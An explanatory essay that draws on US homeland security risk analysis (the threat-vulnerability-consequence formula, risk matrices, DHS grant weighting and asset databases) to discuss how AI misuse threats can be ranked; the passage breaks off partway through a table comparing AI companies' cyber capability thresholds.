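# Lessons from homeland security risk analysis for ranking AI misuse threats

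## Why threats are ranked and what a ranking needs

Threat ranking puts possible attacks in order, usually by how much harm each is likely to do, so that defenders can decide what to deal with first. Police forces, armies and ministries do it routinely, and AI companies and governments now have to do it for AI misuse. Someone might use an AI model to help make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, defraud people or run a covert influence campaign. Nobody can guard against all of these equally, because specialist staff and testing time are scarce. Safeguards also have drawbacks, since a model that refuses more dangerous requests usually refuses more harmless ones too.

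Ranking AI misuse threats has a precedent in US homeland security. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, spent years trying to rank terrorist threats with formulas, scores and probability models. Scientific reviewers later found much of that work unsound.

The department's leaders accepted that they had to choose. Michael Chertoff, who became secretary in 2005, told the Council on Foreign Relations that people badly want their government to promise protection from every risk in every place, and that the government could not and would not do it. Choosing is unpopular, so officials are tempted not to write down their priorities. Their budget still implies a ranking, which probably follows whatever people remember best. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) compares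 two events from 1995. The bombing of the federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, and many Americans can still recall where they were at the time. About 600 people died that year during five days of unseasonable heat in Chicago, which few Americans recall. There may be good reasons to spend more on bombs than on heat, but officials have to give those reasons if they write the ranking down.

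### How DHS came to need rankings

The Homeland Security Act became law on 25 November 2002, and DHS opened in 2003 with 22 components, many of them long-established agencies. The act required the department to assess terrorist threats, compare them with the country's weak points and identify priorities for protection, but did not explain how. The Congressional Research Service's *Risk Management and Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2007) notes that the act and related strategy documents repeatedly used "threat", "vulnerability", "risk" and "prioritize" without defining them. It warns that small differences in definition could greatly affect policy.

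The question became urgent because there was grant money to divide. In fiscal year 2004, one programme split $675 million among the 50 urban areas that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) perceived to be at highest risk, and critics complained that the shares did not match the risks, according to RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005). By 2008 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, was awarding more than 6,000 homeland security grants a year, worth over $7 billion. Programmes with some element of risk analysis accounted for more than half of FEMA's grant money, according to the National Research Council.

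DHS faced the same problem with infrastructure, where the list was longer. From 2003 it collected an inventory of sites and facilities and picked out the ones whose loss would matter nationally. The inventory covered sectors from dams to banking, eventually 18 in all. Biodefence was a third case. The White House and the health department needed to know which biological agents were worth preparing for, and DHS built a probability model for them, the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment (BTRA).

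In April 2005 Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff announced a 60-to-90-day review of the whole department, meant to base its structure and operations on threat, vulnerability and consequence (George Washington University, 2005). Five years later the department counted about 60 risk models and processes, though it admitted to the National Research Council that some were at an early stage.

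### The vocabulary, with one building as the example

The DHS *Risk Lexicon* (2010) contains a small example that introduces most of the terms. There is a 5% chance that somebody tries to attack a building, which we treat as the chance in one year. Guards fail to stop an attempt 10% of the time. If they fail, security equipment also fails to stop it 30% of the time. The lexicon gives no death toll, so we assume that a successful attack kills 200 people.

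**Threat (T)** is the probability that someone attempts a given attack in a given period, here 5% a year. "Threat" can also mean the attacker or the attack itself, and people who rank "threats" are ranking attacks. **Vulnerability (V)** is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds. Both lines of defence have to fail, so V is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, if one failure does not make the other more likely. **Consequence (C)** is the harm done if the attack succeeds, here 200 deaths.

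The chance of a successful attack in any one year is therefore 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, or roughly once in 670 years. Multiplying this by 200 deaths gives an **expected loss** of 0.3 deaths a year. Expected loss is harm averaged over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The name misleads people, because almost every year will have no deaths and a very rare year will have 200. The National Academies' *Lexicon*, which a review committee wrote in 2008 partly to clear up DHS's own usage, gives the example of an even chance of 0 or 100, where the expected value is 50 even though that result can never occur. A hazard that kills one person every three years or so has nearly the same expected loss as the attack on the building, but most people would not regard the two as alike.

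**Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA)** splits an event into steps, gives each step a probability and combines the probabilities. It is usually drawn as an **event tree**, a diagram of successive steps whose branches carry probabilities. For the building, the tree starts with the attempt and forks at the guards, who stop 90% of attempts. The remaining 10% reach a second fork at the equipment, which stops 70% of them and lets 30% through, leaving 3% of the original attempts. Each probability applies only to attempts that reach that step, so the 30% is the equipment's failure rate after the guards have already failed, which may differ from its failure rate on an ordinary day. Engineers developed the method for nuclear reactors and chemical plants, where failures mostly come from valves, pumps and operators' mistakes.

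The owner can estimate the 10% and the 30% by staging mock break-ins and testing the alarms. The 5% is harder to estimate because it describes the intentions of people the owner has never met. For quantities like that, analysts use **expert elicitation**, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts. The questions are fixed in advance, and the method is designed to counter known biases in how people judge probabilities. The National Research Council considered expert judgement, formal or informal, often the best option available when a threat needs a quick response. DHS relied on it heavily. For each of the 18 infrastructure sectors, intelligence analysts and sector specialists wrote about 25 attack scenarios, some 450 in total, and experts scored how likely each was.

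An **intelligent adversary** is an attacker who observes defences, gathers information and chooses accordingly. Suppose the owner of the building trains the guards better and halves their failure rate. V drops to 1.5% and the expected loss to 0.15 deaths a year, as long as T stays at 5%. But a group that notices the improvement may give up, and then the training has reduced the risk by more than this calculation shows. Or the group may switch to the unguarded building across the road. Such **displacement**, an attacker's move to another target or method after one is defended, can leave the city no safer than before.

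These definitions imply some requirements for a usable ranking. RAND measured threat as the probability of a specific attack on a specific target in a specified period, for example the annual chance of a radiological attack on a city's football stadium. If any of those details is missing, two analysts can give honest answers that differ a hundredfold without disagreeing about anything. The unit of harm must also be explicit. The National Academies committee advised DHS to replace the phrase "expected risk" wherever it could with terms such as "expected deaths" or "expected illnesses". Such precision is especially important for AI misuse, because "AI-assisted cyberattack" can mean anything from one stolen password to a regional blackout, and nobody can estimate threat, vulnerability or consequence for a category that wide.

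### Floods and terrorists

In the DHS example, the building also faces a 20% chance of a natural disaster. The chance of damage from either cause is 20.12%, so the attack adds only 0.12 percentage points. If the disaster is a flood, the 20% and the 5% rest on very different evidence, even though they go into the same calculation and look equally reliable.

FEMA's flood estimates start from long records of river levels, mostly from US Geological Survey stream gauges. Statisticians use these records to estimate how often a river reaches a given flow. Hydraulic calculations convert the flow into a water surface and then a map of flood zones, which the government uses to set insurance rates. Anyone can later check the estimates against how often each zone floods. The National Research Council cited hundreds of doctoral theses and a long supply of real floods as means of testing such models. Its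 committee judged natural disaster risk analysis to be the only kind at DHS adequate for supporting decisions.

The historical record for terrorism is close to empty, especially for kinds of attack that have never happened. Intelligence does not fill the gap, because a report rarely gives the attacker, target, technique and timing all at once, and analysts have to piece together fragments. A longer record would also help less than it does with river floods. Terrorists watch what defenders do and respond to political events, so the frequency analysts are trying to estimate keeps changing.

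Ranking these threats is difficult because attackers adapt and data are scarce, but the two difficulties can occur separately. The committee's example of scarce data without an attacker is the delta of the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers in California, where some 1,800 km of fragile levees protect farmland below sea level. A strong earthquake could breach many of them at once and draw salt water towards the intakes of the aqueduct that carries 60% of the Los Angeles region's fresh water. Supplies might stop for nine months. This has never happened, so the analyst has nearly as few records as for terrorism. Fraud is the reverse case. Banks and police can count enormous numbers of frauds, but fraudsters change their methods as soon as one stops working. So the misuses of AI do not all pose the same estimation problem. A biological attack combines scarce data with an opponent who plans, whereas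 data on fraud are plentiful but soon become outdated.

Earthquake planning offers one way to handle an unknown threat (T). Seismologists can estimate long-run frequencies but cannot predict when and where the next earthquake will strike, so governments concentrate on reducing vulnerability (V) and consequences (C) through stronger buildings and faster recovery. The same approach helps with terrorism up to a point, but someone still has to decide which buildings to strengthen.

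AI adds a third difficulty because attackers' tools change within months. DHS completed its first bioterrorism assessment in 2006 and released further ones in January 2008 and January 2010, and its infrastructure analysts reused the same attack scenarios from year to year with modifications. That pace was tolerable when terrorist groups' methods changed slowly. AI developers now release new models several times a year, and each release may change how many people can attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Defenders get the new models too, so V can rise or fall. An estimate that took eighteen months to prepare would describe models that attackers had already stopped using. But a team that re-estimates everything each quarter has little time to check whether its last estimates were accurate.

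### Who ranks AI misuse, and three questions they may be asking

Developers rank threats when they write their safety policies. Leading companies set capability thresholds for some misuses, particularly biological weapons, but not for others. These thresholds are levels of model ability at which a company's own rules require stronger safeguards. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute rank threats when they decide which dangerous abilities to test for, and legislators do so when they write a bill that names certain catastrophes and leaves other harms to existing law. The ranking need not be a numbered list, but it shows in where testers spend their time and which findings can delay a release.

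People who disagree about how to rank threats are often answering different questions. They may be asking which threat is largest now, which is growing fastest, or which countermeasure is worth most. Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs a country $10 billion a year and holds steady, while the expected loss from AI-assisted cyberattack is $1 billion a year and doubles every six months. Fraud is ten times larger, but cyberattack is growing faster and would overtake it in about twenty months if the doubling continued. Suppose also that $50 million would buy either a 1% cut in fraud losses or a 20% cut in cyberattack losses. At today's levels, the first would save $100 million a year and the second $200 million, so the money should go to reducing cyberattack losses even if they never grow.

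To judge whether a threat is growing, analysts have to repeat an estimate using the same method. Otherwise, they cannot tell a change in the world from a change in the model. RAND thought this was worthwhile for terrorism because changes in the level and pattern of risk give some evidence of whether current defences work and where new dangers are emerging.

Choosing countermeasures also requires an estimate of how much each one would reduce the harm. RAND illustrated this with New York and Des Moines, a much smaller city in Iowa. Even if New York faced the greater risk, dividing the money in proportion to risk would be a mistake if the measures available in Des Moines did more good per dollar. That could happen if spending in New York had diminishing returns, or if terrorists responded to New York's defences by going elsewhere. In 2005 neither the methods nor the data existed to work this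 out, so RAND recommended allocating by risk as the next best option, because it reasoned that places at higher risk probably offer more and larger opportunities to reduce it.

For cities that is a sensible stopgap, since the grants paid for much the same planning, equipment, training and exercises everywhere. It is a weaker guide for AI misuse, where the remedies have little in common. For example, checking who orders synthetic DNA does not protect pensioners from phone scams that use cloned voices.

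## Risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence

The calculation for the guarded building (0.05 × 0.03 × 200 = 0.3 deaths a year) follows a formula that several DHS methods used: R = T × V × C, or risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. The formula is much older than DHS, and the National Research Council thinks it may have first been used in nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. In a modern flood study, T is how often the river reaches a given flow, V is the chance that the levees fail to hold it, and C is the damage on the flood plain. V has to cover every way the levees can fail. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans, water rose over some levees, while weaker soil than expected caused others to collapse at water levels they should have withstood.

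Much of the formula's appeal is its simplicity. An agency can also assign each factor to different specialists, with intelligence analysts estimating T, engineers V, and doctors or economists C. RAND saw two further advantages. Results for different kinds of targets are in the same unit, so an analyst can compare an airport with an electrical substation by the injuries expected each year from explosives. Each factor also matches a kind of countermeasure: action against terrorist groups lowers T, surveillance and stronger buildings lower V, and emergency services lower C.

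Congress required FEMA to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence when it awarded grants, but let the agency decide how to combine them. FEMA had neither the staff nor the time to assess every applicant's vulnerability, so it set vulnerability to 1.0 for all of them, which removed it from the formula. Two cities with the same threat and consequence values then got the same risk estimate, even if one was much better protected.

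### RAND's city estimates and RAMCAP

RAND's 2005 study estimated risk for the urban areas that shared the $675 million in grants, using a model that Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a catastrophe specialist, had built for insurers. The model starts from detailed estimates of what specific attacks would do. RMS offered three views of the threat (standard, reduced and enhanced), each of which gave different expected deaths for the cities. RAND merged these estimates into a single set of city shares, using a rule that penalised large underestimates most heavily.

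Most of the expected deaths fell in relatively few cities. This pattern changed little when RAND varied the threat from weapons of mass destruction, though RAND warned that the stability came from the models it had used. A city's share of the population was a poor guide to its share of the risk, hardly better than picking shares at random, while population weighted by density did much better. RAND tested these indicators by simulation, and in one version the true risks could differ from the RMS estimates by up to a factor of ten. This is a fair test of how an indicator holds up if the RMS estimates are roughly right, but it cannot show whether they are.

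Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP) applied the formula to individual facilities. *All-Hazards Risk and Resilience* (2009), from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), traces RAMCAP to a 2002 White House conference where more than a hundred senior executives asked for a way to compare risks within and across industries. ASME wanted a method that a site's own staff could complete within a week. The staff list the critical assets, pair them with standard threats, and estimate the consequences, the vulnerability and the likelihood of each attack. They then multiply the three estimates and compare possible countermeasures.

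DHS backed RAMCAP with a $5 million contract (GovCon, *ASME-ITI Wins Contract To Develop RAMCAP™ Guidelines To Protect Critical Infrastructure*, 2006). The 2006 national infrastructure plan recommended RAMCAP, but the 2009 and 2013 editions did not mention it. By 2016, it remained in use mainly as the basis of a standard for water utilities (White, Burkhart and colleagues, *Towards a Comparable Cross-Sector Risk Analysis*, 2016).

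RAND defines C as the average harm from a successful attack. RAMCAP instead uses the "worst reasonable consequences" and, as White and colleagues point out, leaves users to decide what those are. Suppose a successful attack kills 10 people nine times out of ten and 500 people the tenth time. RAND's C would be 59, while a RAMCAP user might enter 500. That is a defensible choice for planning, but the product is no longer an expected loss. Facilities also become harder to compare, because a plant whose manager assumes worse outcomes will look riskier. RAMCAP did give every site the same 41 reference scenarios, so sites could not choose their own attacks.

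### When the product equals expected loss

RAND defined each factor as conditional on the ones before it. In symbols, where the upright bar means "given":

Expected loss = P(attack) × P(success | attack) × E(harm | attack and success)

P stands for probability and E for expected value. For one kind of attack on one target, this equation is exact if failed attempts do no harm and at most one attempt occurs in the period. V has to be the success rate among attacks that people actually attempt, and C has to be the average harm among attacks that succeed. Analysts who instead estimate each factor separately, averaging over all circumstances, can still safely multiply the results if the factors are independent, meaning that knowing one factor does not help predict the others.

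The first objection listed in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) is that the formula does not adjust for correlation. An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose threats X and Y have the same threat value (T), and the world is equally likely to be in either of two states. An analyst who does not know the state averages vulnerability (V) and consequence (C) across both.

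| | State 1: V × C | State 2: V × C | Product of the averages | True expected loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat X | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.5 × 55 = 27.5 | 45.5 |
| Threat Y | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | 0.1 × 120 = 12 | 0.5 × 66 = 33 | 11.4 |

Multiplying the averages ranks Y above X, although X is about four times worse. This is a **rank reversal**, a change in the order of threats caused by the method or an assumption rather than by the facts. It happens here because the averages don't reflect that X tends to succeed when it does the most harm, while Y tends to succeed when it does little.

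The error here is moderate. Multiplying averages understates X by a factor of 1.7 and overstates Y by a factor of 2.9, so two threats whose true losses differed a hundredfold would still be ranked in the right order. But the possible error grows as attacks become less likely to succeed. Because V cannot exceed 1, the product of the averages can be too low by a factor of at most 1 divided by the average V. The estimate can therefore be as low as half the true figure if V averages 0.5, and as low as a hundredth of it if V averages 0.01. Ignoring correlation can thus cause the largest underestimates for attacks that rarely succeed but are devastating when they do.

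White and colleagues used computer simulations to test whether RAMCAP would perform better with more reference scenarios. They ran the method on a full range of combinations of values, then on randomly generated ones, and found no improvement. Because the simulations varied each factor independently, they could not have revealed an error that arises only when the factors vary together.

The fix is to ask experts how much harm an attack would do if it succeeded. Half of all attempts at X succeed, and nine out of ten of those successes happen in state 1, so the average harm given success is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91. Multiplying 0.5 by 91 gives 45.5, the correct answer. The same steps for Y give 0.5 × 22.8 = 11.4. An expert asked how bad attack X would be in general might say 55, but should say 91 if asked how bad it would be if it succeeded. Few people would notice the difference in wording.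 In *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis*, Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy (2007) derived a formula that looks much like the familiar product but gives each term a clear meaning, which makes it easier to defend.

### Why AI misuse could resemble threat X

Suppose that X is an AI-assisted intrusion into a company's network, and that the two states are a skilled user and a novice. The skilled user is more likely to notice the model's mistakes, and so succeeds more often. The skilled user can also do more damage after breaking in, because someone who understands the network knows which systems the company cannot do without. A novice with the same model usually fails, and may do little damage even after breaking in. V and C are therefore positively correlated.

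Uncertainty about an AI model's capabilities can have the same effect. If a new model is more capable than its testers believe, attackers may succeed more often than expected and do more damage when they succeed. An analyst who enters separate best guesses for V and C assumes that they will not both be too low for the same reason. This assumption matters in practice because recent risk models of AI-assisted cyberattack multiply similar chains of factors.

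Some fraud might be less likely to succeed as the amount grows, because small thefts can go unnoticed while a very large transfer is more likely to make a bank check. In that case, multiplying the averages for threat, vulnerability and consequence would overstate the risk from fraud and understate the risk from network intrusion, and could rank them in the wrong order.

None of this is certain, and the record of terrorism gives reason not to assume it. *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 works on terrorism risk, describes a study of nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008, which found that larger and more experienced groups attacked more often but that their individual attacks were no deadlier. If AI misuse follows that pattern, skill will raise the number of attacks and perhaps their success rate, but not their consequence (C).

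Testers can find out by reporting results for skilled and unskilled users separately. They also need to know who makes the attempts. If novices make nine out of every ten attempts at X, the expected loss per attempt falls from 45.5 to 9.9. Total losses could still rise, because AI may lead many novices to try who otherwise wouldn't. A pooled average would show a falling success rate and could make the problem seem to be shrinking.

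### Cox's other objections

Correlation is the objection that arithmetic can fix most easily. Cox also objected that risks calculated with the formula cannot simply be added together. RAMCAP relies on addition to total a countermeasure's benefits over every pairing of a threat with an asset. If either of two substations can supply a town alone, losing one does little harm but losing both blacks out the town, so an analyst who scores them separately finds little risk at either. An analyst can just as easily overstate risk, because adding the consequences of two different attacks that could each destroy the same warehouse may count the warehouse twice. RAND had also noted that a successful nuclear attack on a city would change the risk to every other target within the area of damage.

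The formula also gives too little information for dividing up a defence budget. RAND's comparison of New York with Des Moines showed why the size of a risk does not indicate how much a dollar of spending would reduce it. RAMCAP partly addresses this, because its last step recalculates the risk with a countermeasure in place and divides the improvement by the cost. It is less useful for combinations of countermeasures. A fence and a camera may each look like good value, but if they stop the same intruders, the second adds little. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, complained that the formula omits what different sets of measures would achieve together.

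Cox also considered the numbers for T, V and C inherently subjective and ambiguous. The phrase "worst reasonable consequences" illustrates the ambiguity. On subjectivity, Brown and Cox remarked that organisations competing for DHS money often had junior staff make up the figures. This is a weaker argument against the formula in particular, because people can make careless judgements when using any method that depends on judgement. Precise definitions would remove much of the ambiguity but would not supply the missing knowledge.

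Brown and Cox were replying to Ezell, who had defended probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism with four colleagues. Ezell complained that Brown and Cox's toy examples did not prove that their own methods would work at full scale. They answered, correctly, that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, so nobody can now maintain that the formula always ranks threats correctly. But a counterexample does not show how often real rankings go wrong, or that the alternatives would do better with the same poor data. Brown and Cox also said that nobody had shown that the formula produced better results than chance. Because the method influenced public spending, the burden of proof surely lay with its users.

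### Why conditional estimates do not repair feedback

In 2010, the National Research Council found that threat, vulnerability and consequence were a suitable way to break risk into parts, but that simply multiplying them was not an adequate way to calculate terrorism risk. It reasoned that the three factors are not usually independent and that choices affecting one factor influence the others. The committee said analysts could, in principle, account for the dependence by estimating conditional probability distributions and multiplying those, but the effects of choices across factors were harder to represent.

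Even the first repair is difficult in practice. To estimate V conditionally, the engineers need to know which attacks the intelligence analysts have in mind, and the estimate of C has to build on both groups' work. The committee found that DHS teams often worked from different assumptions and for different purposes, which made their results very difficult to combine. In a 2007 study of pandemic influenza, the analysts ran seven scenarios and did not try to combine the findings. They passed them separately to decision-makers, who had to judge the overall risk themselves.

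Feedback is a different problem from correlation because conditional estimates apply to only one set of defences. A new safeguard, like the better-trained guards at the building, may lead attackers to give up or go elsewhere. The analyst can't tell which from the original estimates, even after handling the correlation carefully.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who watches a target whose defences vary from day to day and strikes only when the chance of success is high enough. A patient attacker waits longer and succeeds more often than an impatient one. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the attacker's patience, which the formula omits.

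V and C can affect each other even without an attacker. The National Research Council notes that better flood protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, so lowering V can raise C. But floods do not target the weakest levee, and engineers can observe new building as it happens. Norman Rasmussen, who led the best-known US study of reactor safety, warned in 1976 that the study's assumption of basically random failures would not hold for deliberate human action.

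In theory, an analyst could estimate new values of threat, vulnerability and consequence for each defence under consideration, and each product would then be correct, but the formula doesn't help find those numbers. Cox proposed replacing it with models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

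## Scores, weights and risk tiers

Threat, vulnerability and consequence are hard to estimate as real quantities, so DHS programmes often used scores instead. An **ordinal score** gives an order but no distances, so a likelihood of 4 is higher than a likelihood of 3 by an unknown amount. Scores are easy to collect, because an expert who refuses to name a probability may still agree to a 2 out of 5. Doing arithmetic with them causes problems, because it treats the distances between scores as known.

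### Multiplying ranks

The first client for Terrorism Risk Assessment and Measurement (TRAM), a DHS tool, was the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey. According to the National Research Council, experts scored each site from 1 to 5 on features that might attract terrorists, such as likely casualties and symbolic importance. They multiplied each score by a weight, added up the results, and multiplied the total by a similar sum for deterrence. DHS's presenters reported the final numbers to three significant figures.

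Guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority multiplies ranks in a way that suggests one kind of event is exactly twice as risky as another. The software and information company Wolters Kluwer says this is the same mistake as treating 70 degrees as twice as hot as 35.

An invented example shows what this can do to a ranking. Suppose that each step up either scale means ten times more.

| Threat | Likelihood score | Harm score | Scores multiplied | Expected deaths a year |
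|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 (once a year) | 1 (1 death) | 5 | 1 |
| Q | 3 (once in 100 years) | 3 (100 deaths) | 9 | 1 |
| R | 1 (once in 10,000 years) | 5 (10,000 deaths) | 5 | 1 |
| S | 2 (once in 1,000 years) | 3 (100 deaths) | 6 | 0.1 |

P, Q and R have the same expected loss, but Q scores almost twice as high as the other two. S outranks both P and R although its expected loss is a tenth of theirs. Multiplying ranks favours threats in the middle of both scales over frequent small ones and rare enormous ones. Among AI misuses, routine fraud resembles P and a biological attack resembles R, so a middling network intrusion could rank above both without being worse than either.

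Adding the scores would have given the right order here, with totals of 6, 6, 6 and 5. Each step stands for a factor of ten, so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. But this works only if every step on both scales stands for the same factor, and steps with labels such as "unlikely" and "serious" may not. Analysts who define their steps that carefully already have rough numerical estimates and may as well multiply those.

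### Cox's two-by-two matrix

A **risk matrix** is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, usually a colour, and a threat gets the rating of the cell it falls in. Cox's 2008 paper on risk matrices contains an example in which a smaller risk gets a higher rating than a larger one. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains the example and tries it on medical data.

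A two-by-two grid rates threats by likelihood and severity, each running from 0 to 1 and divided into low and high at 0.5. A threat that is low on both is rated low, one that is high on both is rated high, and the two mixed cells are medium. Suppose that worse attacks are rarer, so that likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity. A threat with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.10 is then rated medium, with an expected loss of 0.065. A threat with likelihood 0.40 and severity 0.35 is rated low, but its expected loss is 0.14, more than twice as much. Every medium threat has an expected loss below 0.125 and every low one is at or above it, so an official who dealt with medium threats first would do worse than one who chose the order at random.

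The argument depends on more severe hazards being less likely. Vatanpour and colleagues think this pattern is common, because people have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare. It probably holds across AI misuses as well, since small frauds are very common and biological attacks are rare.

They tested the matrix on 12 infections that a blood transfusion can transmit, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). Even so, the matrix never put a real infection in a higher category than one with a larger calculated risk. They got such a reversal only by generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They did find **range compression**, where very different risks share a rating. The largest risk in the low category was a thousand times the smallest. They advise letting matrices inform decisions but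 not determine them.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. The blood data suggest that this recommendation is too harsh where frequencies are known and the categories rise in tenfold steps, but either condition is rarely met for terrorism or AI misuse.

Cox also worked out which colourings of a matrix are defensible. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains the conditions. Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green one. A small rise in likelihood and severity must not move a risk straight from green to red. Equal risks should get the same colour, at least at the extremes. On a three-by-three grid, only one three-colour scheme meets these conditions. The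 bottom row and left column are green, the top right corner is red and everything else is yellow.

The matrix gives every attack in its bottom row, the lowest likelihood category, a green rating, even one that could kill millions. This is sound for probabilities near zero, where even an enormous harm has a negligible expected loss, but the category also includes probabilities well above zero. A biological attack would probably fall in this category, and the matrix could not distinguish a one in ten chance of it from one in a million.

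### The weights in the grant formula

A **weighted index** multiplies each score by a number expressing its importance and adds the results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the index DHS used to divide its largest homeland security grants. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2008) describes how the method changed. Until 2003 it equated risk essentially with population. For the next two years it added threat, critical infrastructure and population density, and in 2006 it multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence. According to GAO, DHS that year combined an asset-based estimate with a geographic one and gave the geographic one twice the weight.

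By fiscal year 2007, population counted for 40% of a city's score, the size of its economy for 20%, important infrastructure for 15%, and military bases, defence plants and border crossings together for 5%. Threat made up the remaining 20%. DHS officials told GAO they had kept this weight low because they had limited confidence in the threat information. FEMA later cut it from 20% to 10% in some programmes that also prepared for other disasters, so that priorities would depend less on assumptions about terrorists.

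Changing the weight on threat can reorder cities even when nobody has learned anything new about them. Suppose city A scores 90 for threat and 50 for consequence, while city B scores 40 and 60. With a threat weight of 0.20 and the rest on consequence, A is ahead by 58 to 56. With a threat weight of 0.10, B is ahead by 58 to 54. A low weight is also an odd way to express doubt. If officials do not know how much the threat differs between two cities, they should report a wide range for both. If they shrink the weight instead, they are assuming that the difference matters little.

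DHS presented the formula as a product but gave the factors percentage weights, which make sense in a sum. In a product, multiplying every city's threat score by 0.2 shrinks all the results by the same proportion, so the cities' ranking does not change. The National Research Council found that FEMA had chosen its weights ad hoc and that no technical experts outside DHS had reviewed them.

The committee concluded that, with so little weight on threat, the formula came close to using population as a stand-in for risk. This criticism is milder than it sounds, because for 2008 DHS multiplied each census tract's population by its density before adding up the tracts. That brought the formula nearer to RAND's better indicator, population weighted by density. The committee wanted FEMA to say openly that it was using population as a stand-in for risk.

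GAO objected mainly to DHS fixing vulnerability at 1.0 for every place. DHS argued that most of the country was equally vulnerable because people can move around freely. That suggests attackers can reach any city, but not that they would succeed equally often in each. DHS agreed to develop a measure that varied from place to place. GAO reported the next year that DHS had not done so, partly because the 2009 grants had followed so soon after the previous round.

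Despite this, GAO called the method generally reasonable, partly because the top-ranked cities stayed at the top unless the weights changed substantially. Near the eligibility cut-off, very small changes in the 2007 weights affected which cities could apply, although the 2008 version was more stable. Stability is useful, but a formula dominated by population will be stable whether or not population is a good guide to terrorism.

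The definition of an urban area also affected the rankings. It changed from a central city plus a ten-mile ring in 2007 to a census-defined metropolitan area in 2008, and Albany, Syracuse and Rochester in New York State all rose. DHS then expanded the list to 60 areas, partly so that no city would lose its funding. The top seven areas received about $430 million, or roughly $61 million each, while the other 53 received about $352 million, or less than $7 million each. When funding differs this much between tiers, a small scoring error near the boundary can greatly change how much an area receives.

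### The Chicago index

DHS also scored groups of neighbouring sites. Experts rated protective measures such as fences, gates, parking and access control, then weighted and averaged the ratings for each site. They averaged the site scores to obtain a "Regional Vulnerability Index". In a demonstration seen by the National Research Council, which used hypothetical data for part of downtown Chicago, the index rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after a set of security improvements. DHS presented this as "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability".

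The protection score rose by 31.06%, from 52.48 to 68.78, but that does not mean vulnerability fell by the same percentage. If 100 meant perfect protection, the shortfall would have dropped from 47.52 to 31.22, or 34%. Neither percentage measures how many fewer attacks would succeed. The committee could not tell whether expected losses had fallen from, say, $1 billion to $690 million a year, or expected casualties from 1,000 to 690. The index has no units, so it cannot be used to answer such questions, and the BTRA's normalised results have the same drawback.

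The committee also called the four significant figures **false precision**, meaning more digits than the evidence supports. If each index were accurate only to within 20%, the first could be 63 and the second 55, and the improvements would seem to have made the area less secure. This could happen only if the first score were too low and the second too high. If the same experts judged the area both times and were too generous both times, the direction of the change would still be right. Their estimate of its size would still not be reliable to four figures, and DHS needed the size to compare Chicago with other places.

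### The National Asset Database

Scores also depend on what people count. In 2003 DHS had a list of 160 nationally critical sites, which it expanded to 1,849 when Congress pressed for a prioritised list. It then asked the states for more. By January 2006 the inventory held 77,069 assets, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006). They included a petting zoo, a bean festival and a popcorn business. Of the entries, 32,631 were marked as not nationally significant, about three times as many as were marked significant, and the rest were undecided.

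The states had interpreted the request differently. Indiana listed 8,591 assets, more than any other state, compared with 5,687 in New York and 3,212 in California. New York listed 739 subway stations separately, while California entered the San Francisco Bay Area's entire rail system as one item. Illinois, which contains Chicago, reported fewer tall buildings than Indiana. New York supplied only 2% of the country's banking and finance entries, ranking between North Dakota and Missouri.

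DHS replied that critics had misunderstood the database. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* reports that DHS described it as an inventory from which analysts would draw shorter lists, and said that a separate list of about 2,200 critical assets existed and that the inventory did not drive grant decisions. This is a good defence of including the petting zoo, which does little harm in an inventory, but a weaker one of the banking figures, because analysts cannot select a bank that nobody entered. The shorter lists also had problems, as DHS had ranked the 1,849 sites and later decided that the ranking was unreliable.

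The grant formula's infrastructure score used a list of just over 2,000 assets and counted each top-tier asset as three ordinary ones. An asset could qualify for the top tier by threatening more than 5,000 immediate deaths and $75 billion in economic damage in the first year. A top-tier site that threatened 50,000 deaths therefore counted the same as one that threatened 5,001. The way a list is divided can also distort a ranking. A list of AI misuses with separate lines for phishing, password theft and ransomware but only one for biology will make cyber risk look larger before anyone has estimated either risk.

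### What AI developers' tiers contain

AI companies mostly tie their capability thresholds to named levels such as "high" and "critical" rather than index numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' cyber thresholds. Four of these thresholds show how much the definitions vary.

| Company | Level | Attacker's skill | What the model must make possible |
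|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | None given | Fully automated operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of important software flaws |
| Microsoft | High | Low to medium | "Meaningful" help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by finding unknown flaws |
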